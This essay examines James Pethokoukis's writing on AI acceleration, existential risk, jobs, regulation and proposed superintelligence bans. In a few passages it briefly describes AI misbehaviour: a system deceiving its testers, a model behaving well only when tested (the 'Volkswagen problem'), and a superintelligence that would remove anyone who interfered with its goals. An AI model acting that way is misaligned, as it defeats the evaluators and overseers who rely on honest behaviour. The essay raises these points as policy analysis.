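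Reviewers also disagreed about how much he wants from government. Meigs found him "a bit too enamored" of large federal projects, while The American Conservative's reviewer complained that he saw no positive role for the state in such projects. Meigs's reading is more accurate. Pethokoukis wants to double research spending, and he told The Hub that a government "moonshot" for carbon capture might make sense because time is short.

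A former junior colleague at AEI made a better criticism in *Standing Beside History, Yelling 'Go!'* (The Dispatch, 2024). Pethokoukis is skeptical of industrial policy, or government support for chosen industries, yet many of the successes he praises depended on it. The Pentagon's research agency funded work that led to the internet, and government payments helped SpaceX develop its Falcon 9 rocket. He needs a way to distinguish the programs he likes from the ones he opposes. The tests he usually mentions are urgency and basic science, and neither obviously covers a commercial rocket.

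Pethokoukis does not insist on the word "conservative". He told Lindsey that he could imagine having called the book *Up Wing*, and that the actual title was partly "truth in labeling", because he considers himself a conservative and works at AEI.

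## How did AI become central to his writing, and what does he argue?

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Pethokoukis still treated AI as one promising technology among several. When The Hub asked what might end the Great Downshift, he named AI, gene editing, cheaper rocket launches, nuclear fusion and geothermal energy. He called this America's third try at a great leap forward, after the late 1960s and the late 1990s. His main point about ChatGPT was that people can more easily predict which jobs it will destroy than which ones it will create.

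Evidence from before 2022 is thin. In 2020, Pethokoukis interviewed the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord for his AEI podcast, according to the episode note for AEI's *Toby Ord*. Ord had just published *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. So Pethokoukis knew the case for worrying about AI roughly two years before ChatGPT, but one interview can't show how often he wrote about robots and automation in those years.

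RealClearPolicy listed seven of his columns from March to December 2025, at least three of them about AI. They covered AI's demand for electricity, how far off superintelligence still is, and the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work about as well as people can. In one week of June 2026, all three newsletter essays in *FP! Week In Review #37* were about AI, covering the AI company Anthropic, the path to superintelligence and Waymo's self-driving taxis.

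AI is now Pethokoukis's main subject, but he still writes about his others. On 22 September 2026, five of the six items in AEI's list of his latest work named AI or AGI, although one of the five argued that voters would care more about the cost of living. By 30 November only two of six did, because he had turned to the Senate's permitting bill and to when Americans lost faith in progress. Both samples are small.

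### Why faster might be safer

Pethokoukis gave his fullest argument about AI risk in January 2025, in *AI acceleration*. He began with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had predicted AGI by the late 2020s, with superintelligence possibly following soon after as AI systems took over AI research. Aschenbrenner also thought that racing China through this period would be extremely dangerous. He then wrote "Existential Risk and Growth" with Philip Trammell of Stanford. In it, they model how technological progress affects the risk of extinction and conclude that faster progress usually lowers that risk in the long run. Pethokoukis took two reasons for this conclusion from their paper.

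The first is that faster progress shortens the time people spend in danger. If developing AI safely takes ten steps, he wrote, finishing them in five years instead of twenty means less total exposure. Suppose, for illustration, that each year carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. The chance of getting through twenty years safely is 0.99^20, or 81.8 percent, so the total risk is 18.2 percent. Over five years, it is 4.9 percent.

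This works only if the risk comes from the passing of time. It may instead come from the steps themselves, such as switching on a more capable system that nobody fully understands. If each step carries a 1 percent risk however long it takes, ten steps carry a 9.6 percent risk at any speed. If moving faster also cuts testing short and raises the risk of each step to 2 percent, the total rises to 18.3 percent and the slow route is safer.

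AI probably involves both kinds of risk. A lab with poor security is a danger every day it operates, so finishing sooner would help. More time for testing would help with a system that deceives its testers, because it becomes a danger when its makers release it. Pethokoukis's example covers only the first kind.

His other reason is wealth. A poor society may accept danger for the sake of growth, as industrializing countries accepted pollution, while a rich one can afford safety. Existential risk would therefore rise at first and then fall. Aschenbrenner and Trammell call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, whose name economists also use for a similar pattern in pollution. Pethokoukis linked it to his book's claim that rich, technologically advanced countries can solve problems as they arise without needing perfect foresight.

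But someone has to spend the money on safety. Aschenbrenner and Trammell write of "a planner's willingness to pay for safety", and a planner can weigh everyone's interests at once, which competing companies and rival governments can't easily do. Pethokoukis has long doubted that Washington will do much to restrain AI, partly because of political polarization and competition with China. Those are also reasons to doubt that a richer America would spend enough on safety in time.

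He also reported a dissent by Chad Jones, another Stanford economist. Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for growth, and finds that most should accept very little. Each extra dollar matters less as people get richer, while extinction would take everything from them, so even infinite wealth might not justify the risk. Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer, because longer lives offset the risk of extinction.

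The two papers do not directly contradict each other. Jones's dilemma mostly disappears if speed lowers the risk of extinction, since people would get both growth and safety. But if speed raises the risk, Jones's result is a strong reason to slow down. Pethokoukis mentions Jones only in a parenthesis and doesn't settle which case applies to AI. That treatment is too brief for an essay that ends by suggesting that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all".

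Pethokoukis preferred targeted regulation to a general slowdown. He also relayed Aschenbrenner's proposals for tighter security at AI labs, more computing capacity in the United States, a government-industry partnership to build AGI, and an agreement among allies to limit its spread. Six months later, in *Trump's new AI plan is necessary but insufficient*, he criticized the White House for offering no plan for governing AGI or superintelligence.

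### How he treats people who disagree

Pethokoukis gives his opponents a fair hearing on his podcast. In 2025 he interviewed four people who take catastrophic AI risk seriously and published full transcripts. The first was Ord again, two weeks after the acceleration essay. "I love that book," he told Ord about *The Precipice* in the opening, which ivy.fm's *Podcasts about Toby Ord* reproduces. Ord stood by his estimate of about a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century and still rated AI the largest single danger.

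In May he spoke to Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, had compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons. They expect that if one country tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and they want governments to use that threat as a deterrent. This is a problem for the case for speed, because racing ahead would shorten the dangerous period but may also provoke an attack and make that period more dangerous.

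Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, came on in September. He wanted outside audits of AI companies and rules that become stricter as models become more capable. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, followed a month later. He favors free markets but puts the chance of disaster above 90 percent. Miller described AI risk as an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. A company keeps the profit from a stronger model but shares the risk of extinction with everyone else, so it will take too much risk. Miller is probably the hardest of the four for Pethokoukis to dismiss, because he reasons from the same free-market economics.

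His essays are often harsher. He introduced a 2024 podcast, *My chat (+transcript) with tech policy analyst Adam Thierer on regulating AI*, by contrasting the real threat of losing America's competitive edge with AI's "supposed 'existential risk'". In *AI frontier models as America's new frontier* (2026), he accepted that most people who oppose a local data center are worried about its power, land and water use, but he called professional activists "Down Wing through and through". He thought they were using data centers to attack AI, and through it the freedom to pursue material progress.

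That is a claim about motives, and it doesn't answer the activists' arguments. It also describes his own guests poorly. Miller is a free-market economist and Brundage used to work for OpenAI, so neither looks like an enemy of technology.

He was equally brisk with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race between America and China that ends either in human extinction or in a small committee controlling superintelligence. A sequel, *AI 2040*, followed in 2026. In *Superintelligence soon* (2026), Pethokoukis found its economics weak and suggested that readers may treat such a scenario as absurd if one of its key premises is absurd.

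He adapted the rule from a legal maxim about witnesses who lie. It works less well for forecasters who make a mistake, because some of their conclusions may not depend on the faulty premise. Kokotajlo's main recommendation, which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast that August, is to delay superintelligence so that its disruption does not outweigh its benefits. Someone could agree with that and still reject his economic forecast.

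Pethokoukis also argues with conservatives. In *Luddite's lament* (2025), he attacked what he called an anti-AI screed by Republican senator Josh Hawley, and recalled that Hawley had complained in 2019 that America no longer produced grand inventions. The following summer, Princeton political scientist Gregory Conti published "The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here" in the magazine *Compact*. Pethokoukis took Conti to mean that conservatives should oppose both current AI and what it may become. "I couldn't disagree more," he replied in *Yes, conservatives can support advanced AI* (2026), and pointed out that he had written a book on the subject.

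He opened his reply by quoting a writer at Reason to present the magazine *Compact* as part of an "illiberal front" that wants the state to enforce traditional morals and plan the economy. He is arguing with conservatives like *Compact*'s writers, who often don't share his wish to conserve free markets and individual liberty. But a conservative could share his view of markets and still think AI harms things worth conserving, such as children's education or the habit of thinking for oneself, and faster growth would not address that concern.

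### Jobs and productivity

In the autumn of 2026, Pethokoukis was far calmer about AI's economic effects than most people who expect it to be powerful. In *AI and Jobs* (2026), he forecast that AI would disrupt work, but within the kind of changing labor market workers already know. In *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out* (2026), he compared current fears with those of the 1960s, when unemployment was also low and people worried about machines.

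The comparison is useful because mass unemployment did not follow the panic of the 1960s, which shows that widespread fear can coexist with low unemployment and still be wrong. But that decade's machines did a narrow range of tasks, and displaced workers could move to tasks that machines could not do. The current worry is that AI may learn the new tasks too. A forecast based on the 1960s depends on AI not learning them, or at least taking a long time to do so.

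Other economists are less relaxed. In September, Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute described a statement signed by hundreds of economists, AI researchers and industry figures. They said that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, bringing great wealth but also large-scale job losses. The signatories ranged from Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz on the left to Tyler Cowen, a free-market economist at George Mason University. Their view of what could happen is compatible with Pethokoukis's forecast, but they gave the bad outcome more attention than he does.

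He has been just as cautious about the benefits. In *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (2026), he cited a Forecasting Research Institute survey of economists, AI experts, practiced forecasters and the public. In every group, roughly four people in five expected life at the end of 2030 to be much as it was in 2026. The agreement is striking, but the respondents could all be wrong. In late November, in *AI at the Ground-Level for Business* (2026), he predicted that many established firms would eventually learn to use AI well and that new firms would do so from the start, but he advised patience.

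This caution fits the Federal Reserve paper's finding on productivity, which he reported that month. He deserves credit for not announcing that technology had finally raised productivity, despite having waited for that since the 1990s.

### Approval, slowdown or ban

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials with its hacking abilities. Vice President JD Vance called in the heads of the AI companies to ask how small-town banks, hospitals and water utilities could defend themselves. The administration began to consider requiring a government agency to approve AI models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. "Yikes," Pethokoukis wrote in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (2026). He wanted AI companies to publish their safety practices and have them independently checked.

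Supporters of approval can reply that people may learn about a danger from a report card, but the danger remains. The FDA checks medicines before sale because patients can't judge them and may not recover from a bad one. A water utility is in a weaker position than a patient, since hackers could use a new model against it even if it never bought the model. The attack may also happen before the report card appears. In Pethokoukis's favor, approval takes time, and large companies can afford it more easily than new ones.

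Much depends on who does the checking. In an interview for Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the weaknesses of current state laws in California and New York, and what they called the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI company or model could likewise behave well only when tested. Brundage now runs an institute that promotes independent audits of whole companies instead of single models. His proposal is a more demanding version of the report card, and Pethokoukis could accept it without accepting an approval requirement.

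By July, Pethokoukis was taking the possibility of a deliberate AI slowdown seriously, though he still favored continued progress. He had expected neither government nor profit-seeking companies to slow AI down. Following social media regulation had made him skeptical, and he thought the Trump administration incapable of a major governance effort. Then more than a thousand people in the industry signed a letter asking Washington to help set a deliberate pace. He wondered whether the letter, the warnings from chief executives and the backlash against data centers might together produce a slowdown.

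He also noticed that forecasts of AGI on Metaculus and Kalshi, two forecasting sites, had moved later despite rapid progress, and suggested that forecasters might already expect a slowdown. This is hard to test, because forecasters may instead have decided that AGI is technically harder than they thought. He was making a prediction and did not endorse a slowdown.

His earlier skepticism looked right at first. Foster (2026) reported in *AI leaders call for a slowdown* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September that AI was advancing at an unsafe pace. Donald Trump answered that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. But the politics may change. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Amodei has proposed a legal speed limit on using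 AI to build better AI, similar to one Anthropic already applies to itself, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

Pethokoukis accepts two premises of the case for pacing. He recognizes that AI companies have a collective action problem. Each may want to slow down but fears that its rivals won't, so only a rule that binds all of them will work. He also thinks businesses will need years to absorb the AI they already have, in which case delaying the next model by a few months should cost the economy little. His best answer is that an American rule would not bind China. The summary of one of his 2025 columns read, "In the global race to AGI, second place is the first loser."

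He argues most firmly against a permanent ban on superintelligence. He attacked calls for one in September and returned to the subject in October in *Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to "permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI". Pethokoukis compared it to the sacred law in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels that forbids machines in the likeness of a human mind. He preferred Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* series, in which the mathematician Hari Seldon foresees crises that look fatal but lead to a renaissance, as long as people don't panic.

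Pethokoukis argues that when growth is slow, people start to believe that anyone else's gain, whether a billionaire's or an immigrant's, must be their loss. He thinks this explains much of the rise of populism, and he fears what another decade or two of it would do to American politics. He now expects AI to restore growth, so he sees the fear of AI as a danger in its own right.

Pethokoukis assumes what he needs to prove in his comparison with *Foundation*. Seldon's followers have reason to stay calm because his mathematics has already shown that the crises will end well, and nobody has anything like that for AI. Even Seldon's plan fails for a time, when a mutant with powers he had not foreseen conquers the Foundation. Supporters of a ban could reasonably say that superintelligence is more like the mutant than the crises Seldon predicted.

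Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of stopping, argue that nobody can fully specify what AI systems will pursue, because companies train them instead of programming them line by line. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* is hostile to their argument but clearly summarizes their fear that a superintelligence whose goals differed even slightly from ours would pursue those goals relentlessly and remove anyone who interfered. On their view, economic growth can't compensate for that danger. Andrea Miotti, another advocate, wants an international treaty, which Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* rejects, arguing that governments can't ban something that doesn't exist. A treaty would at least address the objection about China, if each side could verify that the other was complying.

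Pethokoukis writes in the *Foundation* essay that advanced AI can speed up the economy even without progress toward beyond-human intelligence. If so, a ban limited to superintelligence would leave much of the growth he wants intact, which weakens his objection to one. His objection is stronger against Yudkowsky and Soares's version, which would make AI research a crime and forbid anyone to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight. A ban that broad would stop useful systems along with dangerous ones.
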